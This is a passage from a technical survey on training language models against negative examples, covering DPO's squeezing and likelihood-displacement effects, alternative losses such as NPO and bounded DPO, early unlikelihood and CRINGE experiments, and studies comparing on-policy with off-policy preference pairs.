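Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration the squeezing effect. For logistic regression, which has a single output position, they prove that lowering log p makes the negative less likely and the most likely of the other labels more likely. They also describe three tendencies that are not guaranteed: likely labels gain while unlikely ones lose, a more peaked distribution concentrates more, and a less likely negative increases the concentration. The threshold above explains all three. The sum of squares approaches 1 as the distribution becomes more peaked, and a small p_neg subtracts little from it, so in the extreme case only the top label gains.

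The effect may explain why DPO on existing datasets lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one, as several groups had found. SFT rarely lowers the probability of the chosen response. Ren and Sutherland also tracked a range of responses similar to each, and none became more likely. On their account, the lost probability went to whatever the model was already most likely to produce, which may not resemble the chosen response at all. They suggest that this could be why some models repeat phrases after preference training. The probabilities fell further in models trained longer with SFT first, as expected if longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked.

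This is a reason to expect on-policy sampling to help. Responses from people or other models often contain tokens to which the policy assigns low probability, and each of these tokens gets a strong downward push when the response is rejected. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives". The loss on a pair with an easy negative is already small, but DPO's weight often fails to suppress the push on the rejected response. On this view, a loss that regulates the push better could avoid squeezing.

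### Shared prefixes in a DPO pair

The three-token calculation covers a negative by itself, whereas DPO raises one response while lowering another. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the quantity that DPO increases is

$$\sum_k \log\pi(y_{w,k}\mid x,y_{w,<k})-\sum_k\log\pi(y_{l,k}\mid x,y_{l,<k})$$

where y_{w,<k} stands for the chosen response's tokens before position k. Take the refusal "I can't help you write this message" as the chosen response and "I can help you write this message" as the rejected one, and treat each word as a token. The terms for "I" are identical and cancel, so this pair exerts no push on "I".

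At the next position the words differ, but the model predicts both from the same context, so their log-probabilities have the same normalising term. Subtracting one from the other cancels that term and leaves the logit of "can't" minus the logit of "can". The gradient raises the first logit, lowers the second and leaves all others unchanged.

The same cancellation changes the result of the earlier example. If the chosen response is a refusal that opens with "I" and the rejected response opens with "Absolutely", a step of size 1 raises the probability of "I" to about 0.49. It lowers "Sure", the most likely token, to about 0.50 and "Absolutely" to about 0.01.

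After the first token where the two responses differ, they have different contexts and different normalising terms. For example, the model predicts "help" after "I can't" in one response and after "I can" in the other, so the upward and downward pushes act on separate distributions. Pushing down an unlikely token after that point in the rejected response therefore still moves probability towards the most likely token in that context. The policy may rarely reach that context, but the update also affects other contexts through the shared parameters.

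Ren and Sutherland express the spread as a product of three factors. The first is the push on the logits in the training example. The second measures how strongly the network's parameters link that example to the response being observed, and the third converts the resulting change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. For DPO, the second factor can differ between the chosen and rejected responses, so equally strong pushes on the two can have different effects on other responses. They leave a detailed analysis of this interaction to future work.

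### Likelihood displacement with one-token responses

In an experiment with a single prompt and one-token responses, Razin and colleagues found that DPO made the chosen token less likely. This would not happen if every logit could move independently. At the first token where the two responses differ, DPO would then raise the chosen token's logit, lower the rejected token's, and leave the others unchanged, so the chosen token would always become more likely.

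Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. Razin and colleagues gave each model one pass of SFT on the chosen tokens, then trained it with DPO on one randomly selected prompt. They repeated the DPO step ten times with different prompts. The table gives the largest average fall during training.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
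|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

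The displacement is benign when the probability goes to a variant of the chosen response with the same meaning, such as "Yes" with a leading space. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic when the responses that gain probability are much worse than the chosen one. This happened when the chosen and rejected tokens were close in meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

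Earlier explanations were limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or tokens, and the SFT phase. Training on one prompt with one-token answers rules out interference. The results were similar without the SFT phase and with IPO, a related preference loss.

Razin and colleagues' explanation starts from how a network computes its logits. The network turns the context into a vector h, the hidden embedding, and stores a vector W_z, the unembedding, for each token z. The logit of z is the inner product of the two. To widen the gap between the chosen token w and the rejected token l, an update moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. This changes the logit of every other token z in proportion to ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩.

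A one-dimensional example shows how the chosen token can lose probability. On a line from disagreement to agreement, "Never" is at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the update moves h in the direction −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, towards agreement. Moving h by 0.5 raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers that of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 0.75. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 0.25, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both.

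Training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps "No" and can outweigh this effect. Real embeddings also have many dimensions. Razin and colleagues often found that much of W_w − W_l was perpendicular to the chosen token's vector, so the update could favour tokens with unrelated or opposite meanings. Their theorem for one-token responses says that the chosen token's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, as this quantity grows:

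$$\langle W_w,W_l\rangle+\sum_{z\ne w,l}\pi(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\,W_w-W_l\rangle$$

The first term measures how similar the chosen and rejected tokens are. The second measures how much the update also favours other tokens, giving more weight to more likely tokens.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each position matter as well. Razin and colleagues turn this part of their analysis into a similarity score, the centered hidden embedding similarity or CHES. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

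$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. If H_w is (2, 1) and H_l is (2, 2), the score is 6 − 5 = 1. If H_l is (0, 1) instead, the score is 1 − 5 = −4. The exact theorem multiplies each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2, while the score sets all the coefficients to one. Razin and colleagues justify this shortcut by observing that most of the coefficients are positive in practice.

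To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and took subsets of 512 pairs around the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset with DPO. The ranking matched the outcome perfectly in OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. The higher the scores in a subset, the more the chosen responses fell in log-probability, while in the low-scoring subsets the chosen responses became more likely. Neither the number of edits between the two responses nor the similarity of their last hidden embeddings predicted the result.

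The subsets differed in length as well as in resemblance, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, while low-scoring pairs tended to have a shorter one. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version of the score when they filter data.

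### Unlikely negatives and similar negatives

The two analyses have conflicting implications for where to get negatives. Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unlikely, which favours sampling negatives from the policy. But two samples from the same policy often share wording and behaviour, and training against a negative that resembles the chosen response can lower the chosen response's probability too. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, where most self-generated pairs contained two refusals, training made the models refuse less often.

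A negative's likelihood under the policy and its similarity to the chosen response are separate properties, so a negative can be both likely and dissimilar. When a policy often complies with the bank request, a scam message sampled from it is likely under the policy and very different from the refusal. A second refusal from the same policy is just as easy to sample but resembles the chosen response. A template beginning with "Absolutely" is unlike the refusal but contains tokens that the policy rarely produces. For refusal training, the theory therefore supports using the policy's own outputs only after a judge has checked that the two responses in each pair behave differently.

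Squeezing can also be harmless or even useful, depending on which response the policy gives most often. If the policy already refuses the bank request 95% of the time, squeezing mostly adds probability to refusals. If it usually complies, squeezing can strengthen the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, reach a similar view of off-policy negatives from the DPO loss. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, a degradation into merely suppressing that response, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the data. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, π_w and π_l, and find that the derivative for π_l is π_w/π_l times as large as the one for π_w. If the chosen response has probability 0.4 and the rejected response 0.1, the ratio is 4. If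 the rejected response falls to 0.001 while the chosen one stays at 0.4, the ratio is 400.

That ratio overstates the imbalance in an actual update. Training changes logits, and a token's probability responds to its own logit in proportion to p(1 − p), which cancels the 1/p in the derivative of log p. The DPO gradient always gives the two log-probabilities equal and opposite weights. A smaller imbalance remains because the push on a token's own logit is proportional to 1 − p, so it shrinks as a chosen token becomes likely and grows toward its maximum as a rejected token becomes unlikely.

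Yan and colleagues tested their account on a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. They gave responses an initial probability of 0.12 to represent on-policy data and 0.02 to represent off-policy data. When both the chosen and rejected responses were on-policy, the best response reached a probability of about 0.6, and little probability moved to unseen responses. After long training, the probability of the chosen responses fell too.

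They then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics. For the on-policy responses, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight samples from the model. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B. The figures are the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Training data | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|
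| No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Chosen off-policy, rejected on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Chosen on-policy, rejected off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs with both responses on-policy did best in both models, and the rejected responses' likelihood fell most slowly with these pairs, as the account predicts. The 33B model's results fit the account less well, because fully off-policy pairs beat both mixtures. The on-policy negatives also differed from the others in more than likelihood, because they were the worst of eight attempts.

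### Changing the loss

Several remedies change the strength of the two pushes and leave the data alone. The simplest adds an SFT term on the chosen response, with weight α. The push on the chosen response's log-probability then has total weight βσ(−m) + α, where m is the margin. The DPO part shrinks as the margin grows, while the SFT part stays constant.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the right α is hard to find. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT push is at least ten times the DPO push, so training moves towards plain SFT. In their plots of the loss, α = 0.1 was too small to correct DPO's behaviour, and α = 10 drove the policy far from the reference model. They also examine DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. In their toy example, it stopped the probability of chosen responses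 from falling but raised it very little for some of them.

Another option is to weaken only the push against the rejected response. Yan and colleagues gave the chosen and rejected responses separate values of β and lowered the rejected response's value. On poem generation, with the chosen response's β at 0.1, lowering the other below about 0.08 brought no consistent improvement. They suspect that lowering it too far makes the method close to SFT.

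Negative preference optimization (NPO) does without the chosen response altogether. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed it for unlearning, in which developers try to remove the influence of particular training data. They drop the chosen response from the DPO loss, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

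The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient of log π multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. This weight is 1 at the first step and approaches zero as the response becomes much rarer than it was under the reference model. If training lowers log π directly, the weight stays at 1. For a simplified logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters' distance from their starting point then grows linearly with the number of steps, but only logarithmically with NPO.

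The difference showed when they trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget invented biographies. When the model had to forget 1% of the biographies, lowering log π gave its best result at the sixth update, after which results deteriorated sharply. This method often left the model producing gibberish. NPO was much more stable, and adding an SFT term on the data to be kept improved it further.

Bounded DPO, from Cho and colleagues, keeps the pair but replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

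$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

The mixture can never fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l), so suppressing the rejected response can lower the loss only by a limited amount. For a single pair, this protects the chosen response. At the start, the policy and the mixture both equal the reference model. If the loss never rises after that, the ratio of π_θ(y_w) to π_mix(y_l) never falls below its starting value, and so

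$$\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;\ge\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

Bounded DPO with λ = 0.5 guarantees that the chosen response loses at most half its probability. The guarantee covers only one pair per prompt and assumes that the loss falls at every step. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, bounded DPO scored 27.15 with Qwen2.5-0.5B, against 25.25 for DPO and 25.95 for DPO with an SFT term. With Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 74.28, 72.73 and 73.53, in the same order. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

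The next table compares how strongly these losses push on a negative, treating the negative as a single token. It uses β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, keeps the chosen response at its reference probability, and scales the values so that DPO's push at the first step is 1.

| Loss | Negative starts at 0.70 | Negative starts at 0.05 | After a fall from 0.05 to 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering log p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
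| Unlikelihood | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| DPO or NPO | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Bounded DPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

At the first training step, only the unlikelihood loss weights a likely negative differently from an unlikely one. In DPO, NPO and bounded DPO, the weight depends on how far the negative's probability has fallen since training began, so these losses can stop pushing down a response that is already suppressed.

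### From a single update to a whole run

These calculations all simplify real training. Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect for one output position, and their wider framework assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. Razin and colleagues use the unconstrained features model, which treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter, whereas real networks compute these embeddings from shared weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of simplified model to flag harmful tokens before an update in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores several samples per prompt. Yan and colleagues train their toy network on the same few examples for up to 2,000 passes, while real DPO runs often make only one.

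The derivations assume plain gradient descent, in which a weaker gradient means a smaller step, but most of the language-model experiments here use AdamW, which rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients. Zhang and colleagues point out that, with AdamW, changing the weights of the loss terms leaves the effective learning rate unchanged. A weight that shrinks every gradient equally would therefore have little effect, and the weights in the table matter mainly when they change the balance between examples, or between the chosen and rejected responses.

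In the 2026 revision of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues argue against extending results about a single update to a whole training run. They take the final model's answers to held-out prompts and measure, at each earlier checkpoint, whether pushing up the chosen responses moves the model towards those answers. They measure the effect of pushing down the rejected responses separately.

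NPO uses only negatives, and its pushes moved the model towards its final answers throughout training. This is consistent with the idea that suppressing some responses steers the model towards particular others. In DPO on UltraFeedback, the push on the chosen responses did most of the steering for prompts like those in the training data, and the negatives showed no clear contribution. For prompts from another dataset, the chosen responses steered the model at first, and the negatives did so later in training. Removing the negative push early or the positive push late lowered the model's win rate, even though each was pushing the model away from its final answers at that stage.

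Wang and colleagues also studied GRPO and proximal policy optimization, which both learn from samples that the policy generates during training. In both methods, pushing down negative responses consistently moved the model away from its final answers. They take this as a sign that on-policy negatives keep the policy exploring alternatives. But these methods differ from DPO in their loss and reward signal as well as in the source of the responses, so the comparison doesn't show that on-policy negatives alone cause the difference.

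## Early experiments with unlikelihood and ranking losses

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers trained language models against negative examples mainly to reduce repetition, dull replies and contradictions. Some of these experiments have unusually clean measurements because a short program can count repeated phrases. Several used negatives from both the model's own outputs and other sources, but few of them isolated the effect of the source.

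### Repetition on Wikitext-103

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. After ordinary likelihood training, the model often repeated itself. Asked to continue a sentence about the languages in a song's lyrics, it wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row. Welleck and colleagues then added two versions of the unlikelihood loss, which penalizes unwanted tokens more when the model assigns them higher probability.

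In the token-level version, the model reads human text, and the negatives at each position are all the words that have already appeared, except the correct next word. In the sequence-level version, the current model reads 50 words of an article and writes the next 100 by greedy decoding, always taking the most likely next word. The negatives are the words in this continuation that repeat an earlier phrase from it, so they are on-policy. Token-level training ran for up to 150,000 updates. Sequence-level training was a fine-tuning stage of 1,500 updates, about half of which used the model's original loss.

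| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy decoding | Repeated four-word sequences, beam search | Wrong repeats when predicting human text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.442 | 0.523 | 0.352 | 25.64 |
| Token-level negatives | 0.283 | 0.336 | 0.311 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level negatives | 0.137 | 0.019 | 0.335 | 25.42 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.013 | 0.293 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.006 | 0.006 | – | – |

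Beam search keeps several partial continuations and returns the most probable one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. In paired comparisons with the original model, crowdworkers preferred the sequence-level model 71% of the time and the combined model 82% of the time. They preferred the token-level model 57% of the time, but this preference was not statistically significant.

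Negatives from human text did more to stop the model from wrongly predicting a repeat when given human text, while negatives from the model's own continuations did more to stop loops in text it generated. But the two versions also use different penalty rules. The human-text version penalises every earlier word, whether or not the model was about to repeat it, and the other penalises only words inside an actual repetition. The drop from 0.283 to 0.137 therefore can't be attributed to the source of the negatives alone.

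In a further experiment, Welleck and colleagues still used the model's own continuations but penalised a random 10% of the words instead of only the repeated phrases. On the validation set, this reduced greedy repetition from 0.429 to 0.253, about as far as the human-text negatives did (0.274). Penalising only the repeated phrases reduced it to 0.130. Much of the sequence-level version's advantage therefore seems to come from choosing which words to penalise. This comparison is still imperfect, because the human-text version had far more training and because a randomly chosen word in a looping continuation is often part of a loop anyway. Penalising 90% of the words left greedy repetition at 0.434, no better than before.

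Random penalties on a model's own text help here because greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, so the penalty always falls on the model's first choice. Goodfellow's calculation shows that penalties on unfiltered samples cancel on average, but that result applies only to samples drawn in proportion to their probability.

The way a model generates its own negatives can also matter. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) combined unlikelihood training with reinforcement learning that rewarded continuations with little repetition. For a small GPT-2 model, the repetition score under greedy decoding fell from 0.056 with unlikelihood training alone to between 0.005 and 0.009 with the reward added. Repetition fell less reliably when they trained on randomly sampled continuations instead of greedy ones, probably because sampled text contains few loops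 to penalise. Even without unlikelihood training, Welleck and colleagues' model had a repetition score of only about 0.015 when it sampled from the most likely tokens making up 90% of the probability.

Son, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Write with Coherence from Negative Examples*, tried unlikelihood training with outside text to make story endings fit the story. They report that penalising repeated phrases worked better than penalising words found only in supplied wrong endings, but they give no figures. As before, the comparison changed both the rule for what to penalise and the source of the negative examples. In one of their two datasets, the wrong endings used for training were random endings from other stories, which may have been too obviously wrong to teach the model much.

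### Dull, hostile and contradictory dialogue

Dialogue models of the time often answered "I don't know" to almost any input. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) had their model reply to each training input and tracked how often each reply had recently appeared. When a reply's share of recent outputs exceeded a threshold, training lowered that reply's log-probability, alongside ordinary training on human replies. On Switchboard, a dataset of telephone conversations, the most common reply made up 37.4% of outputs before this training and 9.8% afterwards, compared with 10.0% among human replies. Because the negatives came from the current model, the penalty on a reply stopped once its share no longer exceeded the threshold.

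The method also made the model produce long, ungrammatical replies that didn't end where they should. Every reply ends with an end-of-sentence token, so every negative example penalized that token. He and Glass fixed this by reducing the penalty on it to a tenth.

Their second experiment targeted hostile replies, using negatives that the model had not written. They compiled 500 sentences such as "you are stupid", then searched for inputs that made the current model about as likely to produce one of these sentences as a normal reply. Training lowered a sentence's probability only when the search found such an input. The negatives were therefore off-policy in origin but likely under the current policy, a combination that few later experiments test.

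On a dataset of Ubuntu technical-support chats, the search succeeded for 16.4% of the listed sentences before training and for none afterward. For similar sentences outside the training list, the success rate fell from 12.6% to 2%. On Switchboard, the rate for unseen sentences fell only from 27.6% to 13.4%, but it reached 2.6% after He and Glass added 2,000 machine-written paraphrases to the negatives. Neither experiment compared two sources of negatives for the same fault, so they show that both kinds can work but not which works better.

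Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, also chose the source of negative examples according to the fault. For repetition, copying and overuse of common words, they penalised the model's own replies. On ELI5, a set of questions with long answers, the share of repeated phrases within a reply fell from 0.617 to 0.055, compared with 0.010 in human replies.

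To train a model against contradictions, Li and colleagues used labelled sentence pairs from an existing dataset, Dialogue NLI. For example, a speaker who has said that he doesn't like running should not go on to say "I love running". Before training, contradictions had a much lower perplexity than neutral sentences (12.5 against 36.7), which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the words that a contradiction shares with the statement it contradicts. Unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9 and that of neutral sentences only to 39.4. Text from an outside dataset can thus supply informative negatives if the model already assigns it a high probability.

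However, the test measured the probabilities the model gave to prewritten sentences and did not count contradictions in the model's own replies. *Rolling With Resistance* later found that a model can learn to rank scripted responses correctly without changing what it writes, so the improvement in ranking is weaker evidence than it looks.

### CRINGE and training in rounds

*The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used supplied negatives first and then the model's own outputs. For each token of a negative, the loss samples an alternative from the model's top predictions and trains the model to score it higher than the negative's token. The loss therefore acts on only those two logits. DPO does the same at the first token where two responses differ, except that the alternative comes from the chosen response.

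Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model's likely alternatives are good. That assumption fails for the bank request. With the earlier probabilities of 0.70 for "Sure", 0.25 for "I" and 0.05 for "Absolutely", the sampled alternative to a negative that opens with "Absolutely" would be "Sure" about 74% of the time. Training would then mostly replace one compliant opening with another.

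In the first round, Adolphs and colleagues trained on labelled examples from existing datasets. The trained model then replied to the same prompts, a classifier labelled the replies as good or bad, and the second round trained on the old and new examples together. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extended the loss to preference pairs and weighted each pair much as DPO does, but without a reference model.

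Xu and colleagues used human preferences on 10,000 instructions for the first round of training. For the second, the first-round model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair. They also added the same second round to DPO and called this Iterative DPO.

| Method and measure | Supplied data only | Own outputs added |
|---|---|---|
| CRINGE, safe replies to toxic messages | 94.5% | 99.9% |
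| CRINGE, replies without contradictions | 95.3% | 96.5% |
| CRINGE, open dialogue, word overlap with human replies | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Pairwise CRINGE, win rate on general instructions | 52.0% | 54.7% |
| DPO, win rate on general instructions | 50.2% | 53.6% |

A language-model judge produced the win rates by comparing each response with one from OpenAI's older Davinci-003. Adding the model's own outputs helped in four of the five rows. The exception is open dialogue, where the supplied negatives were already chatbot replies that users had marked as bad. That may be why adding more model outputs didn't help, though Adolphs and colleagues suggest that the second round may have overfitted to familiar topics.

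This tests the effect of the negatives' source better than the earlier dialogue work did, but it still doesn't isolate the negatives. The second round kept all the earlier data and added good responses as well as bad ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, it also added new prompts and a reward model's judgements. The safety result is further weakened because the classifier that scored the final replies had also labelled the second round's training data. Adolphs and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Perspective API, a separate toxicity detector, and again found strong results for CRINGE.

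Summarisation researchers were also moving towards using the model's own candidates. Liu and colleagues proposed *BRIO* (2022) to reduce reliance on a single reference summary. According to *Abstractive Text Summarization Using the BRIO Training Paradigm* (Lam, Doan and colleagues, 2023), the method spreads probability over several system-generated summaries. When candidates like these are ranked, a mediocre summary can be the positive in one pair and the negative in another, because a negative only has to be worse than the summary it is paired with, as in preference data.

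### What current methods kept

Iterative DPO most directly continues the procedure of generating responses, labelling them and training again. Developers also still combine training against bad responses with training towards good ones. He and Glass needed ordinary training on human replies to preserve the model's abilities, and the SFT term that some developers add to DPO serves a similar purpose. Reinforcement-learning methods such as GRPO score whole outputs, as Lagutin and colleagues did, so they don't need a list of forbidden tokens.

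Hand-written rules about which tokens to penalise have become less necessary. Xu and colleagues returned to the repetition problem using pairs generated entirely by one GPT-2 model. The rejected response was a greedy continuation with a repeated three-word phrase, and the chosen one came from a decoding method that blocks repeats. The original model averaged about 15 repeats per response. Training with either DPO or Pairwise CRINGE brought this close to the human average of 0.9, although neither loss used any information about which words were repeats.

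### From repetition to refusals

There is good evidence that training against a model's own outputs reduces repetition and stock phrases. Separate research groups found large improvements with recurrent networks and Transformers, usually with little increase in perplexity. The evidence that these outputs work better as negative examples than text from other sources, under the same penalty rule, is much weaker.

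Refusal training differs from this work in two ways that affect the choice of negatives. A program can detect a loop without understanding the text, but a judge has to consider both the request and the answer to recognise harm. Loops were also so common that almost any batch of continuations contained useful negatives. In Welleck and colleagues' original model, 44% of the four-word sequences in greedy output were repeats. A model that already refuses most harmful requests produces far fewer useful negatives, so outside text may be the only practical source.

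Nearly any other word will break a repetitive loop, so it matters little where the lost probability goes. On the bank request, it may go to another compliant opening. This work also has no close equivalent of over-refusal. Adolphs and colleagues checked that their safer model still resembled people in ordinary conversation, but the model was replying to toxic remarks, not deciding which requests to fulfil, so a model could pass that check and still refuse to help someone warn a grandmother about fake bank messages.

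Repetition scores are also averages over ordinary prompts, while attackers look for the unusual prompt that works. Of these experiments, He and Glass's search for inputs that elicit hostile sentences comes closest to this. Their Switchboard result is a warning for refusal training because, after the model trained on 500 hostile sentences, the search still succeeded about half as often as before on similar sentences outside that set.

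## Experiments that compare on-policy pairs with off-policy pairs

Most experiments on the source of preference data replace the chosen and rejected responses together, so they can't isolate the effect of the rejected ones. Two studies from 2024 found a broad advantage for pairs that the current policy generates during training. But in later experiments, some models learned more from other models' responses than from their own, and pairs from two weak models improved a stronger one.

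### Fresh samples and downward pushes

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studies two features of preference training separately. One is on-policy sampling, in which the current policy keeps generating new responses to train on. The other is a "negative gradient", the paper's term for any part of the loss that lowers the probability of a response. Existing methods combine these features in different ways.

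| Method | New samples from the policy | Pushes responses down |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen responses of fixed pairs | No | No |
| DPO or IPO on fixed pairs | No | Yes |
| On-policy best-of-N (SFT on the best of several samples) | Yes | No |
| On-policy reward-weighted regression (SFT with more weight on high-reward samples) | Yes | No |
| PPO and REINFORCE (reinforcement learning) | Yes | Yes |
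| On-policy DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes |

Tajwar and colleagues began with a toy problem in which each response was ten tokens long, the vocabulary had 100 tokens, and they knew the reward exactly. The starting model rarely produced the best responses in one version of the problem and often did in the other. They varied how fresh the samples were by changing how many the policy generated before training on them. When it generated many, the policy had already changed by the time the later updates used them. Fresher samples led to faster learning and higher reward in both versions, but stale samples did much less harm when the best responses were already likely.

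They then trained language models to write responses of a particular length. When the goal was the shortest possible response, PPO learned faster with collections of 64 or 128 samples than with 192 or 256. When the goal was the average length in the dataset, collection size made little difference. In a third test, they shortened 95% of the responses in the preference data so that the data no longer resembled the starting model's output, and fresh samples helped even more. When they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions with simulated human preferences, fresher samples also gave higher reward.

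Some of these gains cannot come from negatives, because Best-of-N and reward-weighted regression also did better with fresh samples, and neither method trains the model to make a response less likely. Replacing whole pairs could therefore show an advantage for on-policy data even if the source of the negatives had no effect.

The samples did not have to come from the very latest version of the policy. With best-of-N, two updates on each sample worked better than one, but many more made the results worse. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to its rule for ignoring samples that the policy has moved too far away from. DPO has no such rule for negatives sampled from an older version of the policy.

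One test of the negative gradient held the data fixed and compared DPO with SFT on the chosen responses. DPO did much better than SFT when the goal was short responses, and about equally well when the goal was average length. It also raised reward more with Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. In the toy problem, best-of-N closed most of its gap with IPO when a penalty on rejected responses was added. These comparisons keep the chosen responses the same, so they are good evidence that negatives help, but they do not vary where the negatives come from.

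The two features also worked well together. The table gives final results, with the length goal being the shortest possible response.

| Method | Reward in the toy problem | Response length | Response length with skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO on fixed pairs | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| On-policy PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy reward-weighted regression | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |

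With ordinary data, both versions of DPO reached a length of 1.0, but the on-policy version took 0.4 hours and the off-policy version took 1.3. With skewed data, the off-policy version, which used fixed pairs, stopped at a worse result of 11.8. The reported spread around that figure was 14.0, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Why pushing down can speed up learning

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results with two versions of KL divergence. SFT on good responses minimises the forward version, which spreads probability over everything the target policy does. Reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples minimises the reverse version, which concentrates probability on fewer responses. For a policy p and a target q, one gradient step changes the log-probability of response i in proportion to

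$$\text{forward: } q_i-p_i\qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p_i\left[\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

apart from a constant that is the same for every response. Suppose the policy answers the bank request with polite refusals, curt refusals and compliance in proportions 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and the target is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The forward values are 0.15, 0.35 and −0.50, so the step mainly promotes curt refusals, which are furthest below their target. The reverse values are 0.36, 0.23 and −0.59. This step mainly promotes polite refusals, which the policy already gives more often, and it pushes compliance down harder.

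Tajwar and colleagues also see an advantage in squeezing, Ren and Sutherland's term for this concentration of probability. When the data contains several good responses, squeezing lets the policy quickly concentrate its probability on one of them.

Their practical advice depends on how often the starting model already gives high-reward responses. If it often does, SFT on fixed data may be enough. If it rarely does, on-policy sampling and negatives become more useful. A model that already refuses the bank request 95% of the time is close to the first case for that request. But the same model may rarely refuse when the user describes the scam message as training material, which would put that request in the second case.

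### Explanations for the online advantage

In online preference training, the policy generates new pairs as it learns, whereas offline training uses a fixed dataset. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) confirmed that online training usually performs better, then tested five explanations. The advantage isn't obvious, because the reward or preference model that labels the new pairs learned from the same fixed dataset.

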